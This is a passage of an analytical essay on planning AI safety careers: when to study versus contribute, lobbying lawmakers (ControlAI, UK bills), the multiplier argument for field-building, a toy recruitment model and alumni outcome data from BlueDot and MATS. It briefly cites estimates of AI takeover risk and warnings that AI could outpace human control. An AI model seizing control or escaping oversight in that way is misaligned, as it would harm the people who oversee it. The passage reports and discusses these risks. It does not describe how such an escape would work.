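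He also gave four reasons to act early. Correcting people's course helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as a degree, is useful for longer when it comes at the start of a career. Growth can compound, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least certain about this last reason.

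Ord's paper supports self-improvement, which includes upskilling, but his advice depended on how far away the danger was. He used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", and more into specific risks in the decades after that. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone who cites the paper in 2026 to justify a long period of study needs a new argument that the danger is still far off.

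Ord later added a point from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for preferring earlier work and work on risks that might come early. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, each extra unit of work helps less than the one before, and the number of people working on it is growing. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so one more person makes a bigger difference.

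The effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger has a 20% chance of arriving in 2029, after 100 person-years of work, and an 80% chance of arriving in 2045, after 1,000. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total already done, a year of work now is worth ten times as much in the early case, so that case accounts for about 71% of the year's expected value. When deciding whether to study or contribute now, the graduate should therefore give early dates more weight than their probability alone suggests, provided she has something to contribute.

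Estimates of those dates differ a lot, partly because people are forecasting different events. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expected AI that outperforms the top human experts by 2028. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti quotes Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A person could agree with Hubinger and still think she will probably have ten years.

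Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute saying it was "highly uncertain" whether capabilities would outrun control. With experts this unsure, the graduate can't settle on one date, but she can estimate the chance that the important decisions come before she is useful. If that chance is 30%, she multiplies the plan's expected impact by 0.7.

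The participant who expected such systems by 2028 also made a harsher argument against starting to study now. They guessed that perhaps half of the people who begin serious safety work in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems, because the systems will improve faster. For those people, the skill link almost disappears, at least for research. The participant would already be putting less into the early stages of recruitment.

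Another participant replied that people often do useful work less than a year after getting involved, even some university students, and that the worry applies mainly to projects for high-school pupils. Others argued that newcomers can learn faster by using the same AI models, and that most of the impact comes from work other than research. Someone conceded in reply that the argument is much weaker for policy and communications, but added that newcomers who can't help with research will find it harder to attract mentors, and that people without enough background will soon add nothing by managing AI agents, because another agent could do the managing.

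The claim about useful work within a year is based on someone's impression of the people they have seen, and people who drop out are easy to miss. It shows that a short route exists, but not how likely someone is to follow it. The claim that half never catch up is also a guess. The graduate can't use either claim to put a number in the table, but both are reasons to produce something useful early. She could start counting the suppliers that skip the checks in the third month of her course and send the result to the research group. If the group uses it, she has skipped most of the waiting, and if it isn't interested, she has found out before spending another year preparing.

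### Whom to ask, and when

For a networking plan, she has to write down whom she will ask, what she will ask them to do, and when. "Get to know people in AI policy" has none of these. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. A researcher who has found a flaw in the draft could instead plan to ask an aide to one of these representatives to change a particular clause before they introduce a final text. Going to a conference to meet that aide is then a reasonable step.

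The request can come much earlier in the chain. The graduate might ask a researcher to read her supplier count by March and recommend her to the group if it is good. Writing down the request stops her from counting a pleasant conversation as progress.

Many people who build networks say they can't name the request yet, because they are gathering contacts and credibility for a decision nobody can foresee. Ord gives the best theoretical argument for this. He argues that nearsightedness is less of a problem for influence, money and advocates than for specific research, because people can use these resources for whatever the final steps turn out to be. But he counts influence as self-improvement only if it lasts and needs little upkeep, and political influence often doesn't last. lgonza notes in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the Conservative Environment Network, a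 caucus built over 15 years, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

Gabriel Alfour thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He designed the strategy of ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded to get governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says experts warned the group that it couldn't raise extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation with lawmakers, because these were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming extreme. Some recommended talking about current issues instead.

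Alfour describes four steps for influencing lawmakers: get their attention, inform them, persuade them, and get them to act. He believes policy organisations spend too much effort trying to be respectable enough to persuade. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers already care about staying alive and most haven't heard of the danger. ControlAI therefore sends them cold emails, briefs them in person and asks for their public support. The "spectre" of the title is his name for the way people who fear extinction keep finding clever reasons to do something other than tell politicians so.

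According to Alfour, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers by February 2026, and 112 had supported its campaign. ControlAI's own page similarly lists over 150 parliamentarians briefed since November 2024 and over 100 supporters, plus a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. lgonza counted 125 supporters by May 5, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the briefings. Of the politicians who didn't support the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed. The assessment isn't independent, because members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote it, and they disclose this.

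The 48.5% figure is unusually valuable for a chain because it measures how likely a lawmaker is to do what a campaigner asks. But it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, so anyone planning a similar campaign would also need to know how many ignored the emails.

They would also need to know what a signature leads to, a question that readers of Alfour's essay raised. Lawmakers sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. One commenter counted only 35 signatories among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found just one, Ben Lake, talking about superintelligence. Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement,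 from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

Some backbenchers who signed have gone on to take those harder actions. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's input, that would give ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In November Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, whose interest in AI the commenter had doubted, would lead that debate.

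The government has been harder to persuade. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, to support Sobel's bill, but No 10 replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Mondaq reports that the government also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI, and that bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. ControlAI has mostly briefed people who don't control the government's decisions. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

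A law can still follow a campaign that collects MPs' signatures. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005 and got 412 MPs to sign a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But about 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition, and climate change was already a familiar issue. So far, ControlAI has much more reason to expect lawmakers to listen than to expect ministers to legislate.

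The best case for patience is what happened on November 30, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it and cited AISI's letter in support. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI had spent years becoming good at testing models, so when a Prime Minister wanted to know how bad things were, it could tell him, and he could repeat its assessment without sounding extreme.

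Burnham also remarked on how fast interest in AI had grown since he took office in July. Only people who had built up expertise before then could use such a moment. The same month, a committee of MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs had heard from former employees of AI companies, who could describe the industry's safety culture from experience.

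Asking too bluntly may also do harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while campaigners talked more about extinction. The survey can't show that the campaigning caused the fall. The essay also credits ControlAI with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians using the same message, so the message may work better in private briefings than as a public slogan.

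None of this supports collecting contacts indefinitely. AISI earned its credibility by doing direct work, and when it got the Prime Minister's attention, it warned him. ControlAI's briefings and the summer's incidents may also have helped, though nobody can say how much each contributed. A plan to wait before asking for anything can pass the test if it specifies in advance what the request will be and what would trigger it. For instance, an official might plan to recommend compulsory testing before release the next time a minister asks about AI risk. Without a plan like that, asking now is usually better, because the campaigner learns something about the link even from a refusal, and a contact may leave office before a better moment comes. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, for example, and in July there was a new Prime Minister.

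### A plan that helps and the best plan

A plan that passes this test could help but still be a poor use of a person's time, as the conversation with relatives about extinction showed. The archery target gives a rough way to compare plans, and its author sees two ways to do better. People can move inward by getting jobs closer to the decision or aiming their advocacy at people who are closer. They can also take many shots from further out, which is how the author describes BlueDot Impact, an organisation that plans to teach thousands of people a year, including civil servants, about AI risk. If each ring has five to ten times less impact than the one inside it, 1,000 civil servants two rings further out than a president's adviser would together have 10 to 40 times the adviser's impact. This holds only if the course changes each civil servant's actions as much as a good briefing would change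 the adviser's.

The formula compares two plans more closely when they have the same endpoint, because the later links and r are often the same for both and cancel out. Suppose the graduate is choosing between studying first and applying now. If she studies, she might have a 0.7 chance of having the skill, 0.2 of being hired and 0.5 of being in time, which multiply to 0.07. If she applies now, the chances might be 0.4, 0.15 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.054. Studying is slightly ahead on these invented numbers, but it falls behind if her chance of being in time drops from 0.5 to 0.35. She could also apply now and start the course if nobody hires her, which is easy to overlook when the plan begins with a course.

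Different endpoints are much harder to compare because r can vary enormously. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports tentative estimates by Greenblatt, a safety researcher, of the chance of an AI takeover. He puts it at about 45% with roughly today's effort to prevent it, and about 7% with a slowdown and a strong, enforced international agreement. The difference is 0.38, compared with 0.001 for the decision in the graduate's table. To match the graduate's original 4.2 in 10 million, a campaigner would have to raise the chance of such an agreement by only about one in 900,000. But she has no good way to tell whether a year of her campaigning would do that, or whether a thousand people already asking for the agreement have made her efforts unnecessary.

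## Field-building and the multiplier argument

Suppose the fellowship offers the graduate a job helping to run it, guiding thirty people a year towards research jobs like the one she wanted. As with Ryan Kidd's work at MATS, this would add a link to her chain, but it would also give her thirty chances a year instead of one. People who recommend field-building think the benefit of the extra chances far outweighs the drawback of the extra link.

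### The argument and its two premises

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal begins by comparing a little time spent on direct work with the same time spent persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, the person loses a little of their own direct work but adds the friend's whole career, so their lifetime impact almost doubles. Bergal calls this the naive case for field-building. She writes that whether it holds depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability.

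She has much more evidence about persuasion. Her team's surveys and the career histories she collected convinced her that simple interventions often change people's careers, even though careers might seem too chaotic for outsiders to steer. In her experience, a workshop or course doesn't have to be exceptional to do this, perhaps because it lets newcomers talk to people who already do the work. Essays and videos are riskier because most reach hardly anyone, though a few reach an enormous audience.

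Bergal thinks many of the people whom Apollo, METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers are now hiring would have more impact founding a field-building organisation or joining one early, though she admits she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with the direct work that field-builders give up. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for field-building, then chose field-building because she thought that team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the technical grants look significantly better than they did then.

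Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told Bergal that MATS looks at least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting safety research done, but he didn't know how many of the people she had in mind could found something. Greenblatt, also at Redwood, agreed with her and added that research and field-building help each other, so researchers should spend more of their time on field-building. These opinions carry some weight because both men do direct work, although Bergal chose whom to ask.

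80,000 Hours uses BlueDot Impact to show how large the multiplier might be. BlueDot has seven staff. Its courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but even at 1% the total would be about ten careers, more than the seven its staff could have supplied themselves. 80,000 Hours concedes that the real figure is more complicated, since some alumni will leave the field and course facilitators deserve part of the credit. 80,000 Hours also has a stake in the argument, because it is a field-builder and Bergal's team funds it.

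The comparison with seven careers assumes that the alumni are as good as the staff would have been. 80,000 Hours argues in the same review that the best people in a field produce considerably more than their peers. If a researcher would have achieved as much as ten ordinary recruits, she has to bring in more than ten of them, or two people like herself, to achieve more by recruiting than by doing research. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who is better at finding able people than at research, and weakest for an outstanding researcher whose recruits would mostly be average.

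### The meta trap

Most of the criticism of this argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplied many of the early recruits to AI safety. Effective altruists call recruiting and fundraising "meta" work because they are one level removed from the good they are meant to do. In 2015 Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, accepted the multiplier logic and gave money to such projects himself, but he worried about what would happen if the movement took it too far.

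One of Wildeford's examples was a plan that he had funded in some form. A donor pays someone to find volunteer mentors, who advise new student groups, which recruit students, who graduate and give money to good charities. Each step can multiply the donor's impact but can also fail. For instance, the mentors might be no better than the paid employee would have been, or the groups might attract few donors. People are bad at judging such chains because a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is. Wildeford granted that the plan could still have a high expected value, but he worried that each further step might add more risk than leverage.

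Wildeford's other worry was that the chain might never reach direct work. At college he had joked about starting Club Club, which would meet only to recruit members for itself. Student groups fall into a similar "meta trap" if they persuade their members that starting more student groups is the best thing anyone can do, because then nobody does the work the groups were for. A movement can't easily avoid this by planning to change direction later, because it doesn't know how much time it has, and people who have spent years learning to recruit may not be much good at anything else. Wildeford also noted that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had attracted many of its donors through good research, with little marketing. He proposed to examine a plan more sceptically the further it was from the result, and he put half of his own donations into direct work.

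Stefan Schubert, a philosopher, replied that people are usually biased against indirect work because its effects are harder to see. Since the Scientific Revolution, a growing share of people have worked on improving how others work, for example by inventing better ways to grow food, and progress has been much faster. Wildeford thought people in general had this bias but effective altruists had the opposite one.

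AI safety in 2026 looks more like Schubert's description. According to 80,000 Hours, thousands of people applied to one round of a fellowship at the policy institute IAPS, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos, which trains students to run university safety groups, has found that most of its trainees pursue research instead. A field in the meta trap would have plenty of recruiters and nobody to do the research. But this evidence only shows what people want to do and doesn't tell us what their research achieves.

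Rohin Shah, who was organising effective altruism groups when he took up the argument in 2016, doubted that Club Club would happen, because it would require an organisation somewhere down the chain to abandon its purpose. He expected some impact, but much less than people claimed. One reason is that each organisation may overestimate its own effect, and these errors multiply, as in the graduate's table. Each may also focus on its own measure of success. A student group that counts pledges to give to charity can get more of them by offering free food and applying social pressure, but students recruited this way will be more likely to break the pledge.

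Shah also described how several organisations can each take full credit for the same person. In his example, Alice hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop, gets career advice and signs two pledges run by different charities. She then does $2,000 worth of good. Each of the five organisations spent $1,000 on her, and each can truthfully say that she would not have done this good without them, so each reports two dollars of good for every dollar spent. Together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 of good. Shah invented these numbers and thought the real ratio was better. At the time, he wanted such organisations to get more money. But his example shows that a funder can't add up the careers that each programme reports.

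Finally, he distinguished average from marginal impact. An organisation usually does the most effective things first, so the next dollar goes to something less effective than the average. Even if BlueDot's figure of 100 careers is right, we can't infer from it how many more an eighth employee would add.

### A toy model of recruitment

A toy model makes it easier to tell when recruiting people who recruit others pays off. Suppose that a share q of recruits do direct work, and that each of the rest recruits r further people. Write T for the number of direct workers who eventually result from one recruit. With probability q the recruit is a direct worker and counts as one. Otherwise the recruit brings in r people, each of whom leads to T direct workers in turn. So

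T = q + (1 − q)rT, which gives T = q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

as long as (1 − q)r is below 1. If half of the recruits do direct work and each of the others recruits 1.5 people, T is 0.5/0.25, or 2. One recruit is then worth two people who are certain to do direct work. If only a tenth do direct work and each of the others recruits 0.5 people, T is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and the recruiter would have done better to find one person who wanted to do research.

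While the formula applies and q is above zero, T is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1. The share who do direct work affects the size of the gain or loss, but a recruiter has to bring in more than one additional person to make up for the direct work they aren't doing. If recruiters appear to bring in 1.5 people each but a third of those would have joined anyway, r is really 1 and recruiting gains nothing. If two organisations both count the same 1.5 people, r is 0.75, and with half of the recruits doing direct work, T falls from 2 to 0.8.

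When (1 − q)r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because the movement grows without limit. This growth is the mathematical version of Club Club, and it can look like a great success. Suppose a tenth of recruits do direct work and each of the others recruits 1.5 people. Each generation is then 1.35 times the size of the last, but the first three generations, counting the original recruit as the first, yield only about 0.42 direct workers (0.1 + 0.135 + 0.182). Five generations yield slightly less than one. If it takes two years for a recruit to start recruiting others, the fifth generation arrives eight years after the first, when the decisions that mattered may already have been made. A movement that expected to have fifty years could sensibly accept these numbers.

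The model makes several generous assumptions. Everyone in it either does direct work or recruits, but about six in seven of the people BlueDot has reached don't have a full-time safety job. If half of the recruits do direct work, a quarter recruit 1.5 people each and a quarter drop out, T falls from 2 to 0.8. The model also treats all direct work as equally good and never harmful.

### Filling a job and promoting a movement

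These objections don't apply equally to all field-building. Suppose the DNA research group in the graduate's plan has been looking for a lawyer for six months, and she finds one who wouldn't otherwise have heard of the job. The lawyer will draft legislation, so there is no danger of Club Club. The group has already chosen its cause, so nobody has to decide which one deserves support. Errors have little room to multiply, and the measure of success, whether the lawyer starts work, is hard to game.

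But some of Shah's objections still apply. The group might have found an equally good lawyer the following month. A careers adviser, a job board and the graduate may all claim credit for the same hire. And the lawyer might be bad at the job or offend the only Republican senator who was interested.

Someone who promotes concern about AI in general, for example by running an introductory course or a student group, faces all of these problems as well as the meta trap. Mark Xu's *Meta-EA Needs Models* (2021) complains that people who do this often haven't decided what they are trying to achieve. In an argument with an imagined friend, Xu suspects that the best people would have joined anyway. The friend replies that some of them might not have, and that the others can at least start sooner. Xu answers that these are completely different goals. Creating a career that wouldn't have existed adds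 perhaps 10 to 50 times as many working years as speeding one up, so a promoter who doesn't know which is happening can misjudge the value of the work by the same factor.

The gap in value between adding a new career and starting an existing one sooner is smaller if AI develops quickly. A new forty-year career is worth forty times as much as starting an existing one a year early, but only about five times as much if the important decisions come within five years. So people who expect AI to develop quickly have more reason to value programmes that help committed people start work sooner.

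Xu wants field-builders to say whom they are targeting, what the end-game is and how their activity leads to actions that concretely improve the world. He points to GiveWell, which has uncertain estimates but publishes a model that others can check line by line. The friend objects that a movement has too many possible goals for this, and that any agenda would be "shot to pieces within the week". The friend would rather people did things that are useful in many situations than worked backward from a victory that may be impossible.

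That reply is reasonable for a student group, which can't predict what its members will do in ten years. It's less convincing for a programme that trains people for a particular kind of job, because its staff can ask employers whether they are hiring.

A more recent LessWrong essay describes people who struggled to move into research after finishing BlueDot's course. Its author, who used to draw charts of the route from introductory course to research career, later met people who had believed that a series of courses would make them AI safety researchers, but then found it very hard to get into programmes like MATS. Some gave up on the field. The author heard similar complaints from people who took introductory programmes this year. A few conversations can't show how common this is, but an organiser who measures success by attendance could count all of these people as successes.

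The essay's remedy is for field-builders to do the work themselves before guiding others into it. Someone who has spent a year on a research idea that failed knows what a newcomer will need when the same thing happens to them. Without that experience, field-builders make decisions whose consequences fall on other people, and they may never notice their mistakes. The essay suggests six months of research before running a research programme, and a year of running an organisation before starting an incubator for them. This is probably too strict as a general rule, because the person who books the rooms and arranges the visas doesn't need research experience. It makes more sense for whoever chooses the participants and decides what they should work on.

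The author also fears that training programmes make researchers think alike. A standard pipeline works well if everyone knows where it should lead, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe. The essay cites Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, which says that

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

If two forecasters both guess 2030 for something that happens in 2040, their average is ten years off. If one guesses 2030 and the other 2050, each is still ten years off, but their average is exactly right. A research field doesn't average its guesses, so the theorem is only an analogy. Still, if one laboratory's researchers mentor most newcomers and are wrong about what matters, most newcomers will probably be wrong too.

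### Whether field-building sped up AI

In the toy model, a bad recruit only wastes a place, but a recruit can also make things worse. The most serious accusation against field-building is that it helped create the companies that now build the most powerful AI. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through an event run by the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation that Thiel had funded. Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to work on AI risk, also invested early. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $30 million to OpenAI. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic, promising to put safety first, and Tallinn was again an early investor.

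Some people inside the movement regret this. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong conversation between Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who both help run the site. One of them claims that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities around them, played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies and had quite a large effect on how soon advanced AI would arrive. He was unsure, but said he would feel better about a world without any of the three companies. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the quotation, agreed about the influence and congratulated the movement on it.

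The same dispute came up under Bergal's post in 2026. One commenter argued that if these companies count as results of field-building, which isn't clear, then field-building has probably been strongly harmful so far. Habryka replied that this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms so broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of worrying about the problem for altruistic reasons and being one of the few groups people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding things up.

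Bergal agreed, and added that the same efforts had produced the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She thinks that without this movement, AI would have arrived only slightly later, and the world would have understood the danger less and had less time to prepare usefully.

Her case depends on how much later AI would have arrived, and nobody has measured that. Tallinn has argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have raised it from ordinary venture capitalists. This seems right for Anthropic, whose founders had already built leading models. It's less convincing for DeepMind, which was looking for investors in 2010, when few people took the idea of human-level AI seriously. Even a five-year delay would have been worth little if almost nobody was working on safety, though it would have been worth a lot if that work had grown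 anyway.

The history is less relevant to deciding whether to run a fellowship now. As Bergal points out, so much money and talent goes into AI for commercial reasons that one more programme will hardly speed it up. Another commenter raised a more practical worry, that programmes train people who then go to work on making AI more capable. Somebody replied with a made-up example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

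That calculation is too forgiving. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and only 100 into safety would also improve the ratio, to about 9.9 to 1, but few people would want to fund it. More capabilities researchers may bring dangerous systems sooner, which the ratio doesn't measure. A programme's value depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does compared with the good one safety researcher does. A commenter from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher of median ability makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 was also possible, and added that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. With that split, MATS does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

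Another participant questioned this way of counting people. Some safety research makes today's models more reliable and therefore more useful, which lets companies build and release stronger ones sooner. If the methods stop working on much more capable systems, the researcher who developed them has mainly helped to speed up AI development. The participant no longer believes an extreme version of this argument, but the argument still means that a recruit's job title isn't enough to tell whether they have lowered the risk.

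### When a complete chain raises the risk

A chain can hold at every link and still do harm, because it traces only one effect of each step. Suppose a field-builder wants a company whose leaders take extinction seriously to be at the front of AI development, so that it can hold back a dangerous model. The field-builder recruits good engineers, the company hires them, it becomes a leader, and it eventually holds back a model. Every link has held, but the company's success may also have pushed its rivals to move faster and brought the dangerous models forward by two years.

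The harm in a case like this also tends to come early, before all the links needed for the benefit have held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit depends on four links, each with a 50% chance of holding, and that if all four hold, the probability of catastrophe falls by 10 in 10,000. The chance that all four hold is about 6%, so the expected benefit is about 0.6 in 10,000. If the first link alone raises the probability by 2 in 10,000, the expected harm is 1 in 10,000. The plan makes catastrophe more likely on balance, even though the benefit, if it came, would be five times as large as the harm. Field-builders should therefore ask what else each link would cause, and whether that would happen even if the rest of the chain failed.

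Bergal lists other harms that arise early, such as giving a wide audience a distorted version of the argument, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and giving power to people who misuse it. She gives Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of serious harm. She thinks the benefits have substantially outweighed these harms, but she doesn't set out the calculation.

Habryka thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. He has no one-sentence rule for telling them apart, but his best short test is where the recruits end up. He is wary of programmes that mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming more powerful themselves. He favours programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand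 accurately what is going on. By that test, two programmes with the same curriculum can have opposite effects if their graduates take different jobs.

### What a field-building plan has to specify

Field-builders should therefore decide which jobs they want to fill before they choose whom to train. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for safety organisations in Berkeley, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 as fellows in anything else. Those figures don't show how many jobs of either kind exist. But IAPS and others struggle to hire operations staff, and together with the figures this suggests that another course for aspiring researchers needs a stronger justification than a course for people who can run organisations.

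Some people doubt that the field has enough good ideas to employ many more researchers. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* replies that several research agendas could take on more people, including AI control and scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. It adds that if ideas are scarce, the field should fund contests and incubators to produce more. This is a fair answer to the claim that newcomers would have nothing to study, but a field-builder still has to find out who would supervise and pay them.

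The plan should also specify the people to recruit, in enough detail to rule most others out. Unlike "talented students", a description such as "lawyers who have drafted regulations for a federal agency and might leave it this year" helps a recruiter decide where to advertise. It also makes it possible to check whether these people would have come anyway. If half of them have already applied to similar groups, the recruiter is mostly speeding up careers or getting credit for someone else's work.

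Last, the plan needs an endpoint that the job contributes to. The graduate with the fellowship offer might plan to recruit two such lawyers by next summer for the DNA research group, which can't finish its bill without them. A member of Congress could then introduce the bill before the end of 2027. The graduate should ask the group whether it has the vacancies and the money to hire them. She should also ask what the lawyers would do if Congress rejects the bill. If they could draft a similar rule for a state legislature, her work would still have a useful endpoint. If their next best option is helping an AI company to weaken regulation, she should count that as a downside of recruiting them.

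## What surveys, alumni records and cost models show

Before the graduate recruits anyone, she can look at what happened to the people other programmes recruited. Training organisations and their funders have published a fair amount about how many participants go on to work in AI safety, but much less about what those people then produce. Nobody has measured how much that output has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

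### From a programme to a new career

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started with people already in or near the field and asked how they had got there. Eli Rose, one of its grantmaking staff, ran the first survey in 2020. He invited mostly people whom the foundation's staff or advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good. He also favoured people whose careers had probably changed recently, because he wanted to know what was working at the time. The survey had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's general survey of effective altruists, but each answered many more questions, including some about their life story. Open Philanthropy asked in several ways what had influenced them, which gave it several measures of each organisation's influence.

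Bergal reports a similar survey from 2023. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and training organisations, and some promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four biggest influences on their current career, without giving them a list to choose from. Some named their partner or their own curiosity, but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences (12%). 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before most people. Only six people named MATS, which had taken its first fellows in winter 2021–22.

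This is decent evidence against the idea that careers are too chaotic for a programme to affect, but it doesn't show how often a programme succeeds. The 82 people who credited a university group are only the successes. They would be about 8% of all members if the groups had 1,000 over the years, but 0.4% if the groups had 20,000. The survey also doesn't compare them with similar people who never joined a group, so it can't show how many of the 82 would have entered the field anyway.

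The 60% is also hard to interpret because it depends on how much of the field the foundation pays for. If it funded every programme, anyone who credited any programme would count towards the total. Respondents could name four influences each, so several organisations can claim credit for the same career, as in Shah's example of Alice. And they were reconstructing their own past for a funder that some may have hoped to get money from. Open Philanthropy said the 2020 survey had probably missed many people doing valuable work because its advisers either didn't know them or had misjudged them.

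BlueDot Impact instead tracked everyone who took one of its courses. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 participants were working on AI safety at the start, and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. *2022 AI alignment course*, a forum version of the same assessment, adds that BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants and spent £440 on each student. The share working in the field therefore rose from 5% to about 36%. BlueDot looked up each participant online as well as surveying them, so the count depends less on who replied.

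BlueDot attributes 20 of the 105 new careers to its course. Those 20 people had expressed no interest in an AI safety career in their original applications, so BlueDot treats them as people who wouldn't be in the field without the course. It says the course helped the other 85 get there sooner. On that estimate, the course added one career for every 17 students, at a cost of about £7,500 per career.

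The 20 could be too high or too low. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and some people with no interest in AI safety that January might have become interested without any course. Some of the 85 might have wanted such a career but never managed it without the course. The estimate is still better than an assumption like that of 80,000 Hours, which supposed that BlueDot deserves credit for about one in ten of its alumni now in the field. BlueDot's own estimate for 2022 comes to about one in six.

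More recently, 25% of BlueDot graduates reported landing "impactful roles" within six months, according to a March 2026 copy of BlueDot's homepage kept by Longterm Wiki. This figure is less useful because it can't be compared with the 36% without a definition of an impactful role and the number of graduates who answered.

MATS, which takes people later in their careers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work: 49% had a job or internship in alignment, and 29% were working independently, often without an employer who had judged them worth hiring.

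The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, of whom 85 did not respond. The true share in alignment would be about 36% if none of those 85 worked in the field, and about 90% if all of them did. It is probably closer to the top of that range, because MATS has since reported a similar share for a larger group. In its announcement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. The 80% covers only those earlier graduates, but MATS elsewhere gives it for "alumni" in general, next to a total of 446 fellows, many of whom finished too recently to count.

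Christopher Clay compiled a dataset from the profiles of 647 fellows and alumni of nine programmes, including MATS and GovAI. Of these, 139, more than one in five, had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes may be counting the same person. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought inefficient, though a reader replied that some people need six months of funding and mentoring instead of three. Clay also counted seven people who had gone directly between MATS and ARENA, a course in the engineering skills that safety research needs. This confirms that ARENA is one route into research but doesn't show how many of its students get no further.

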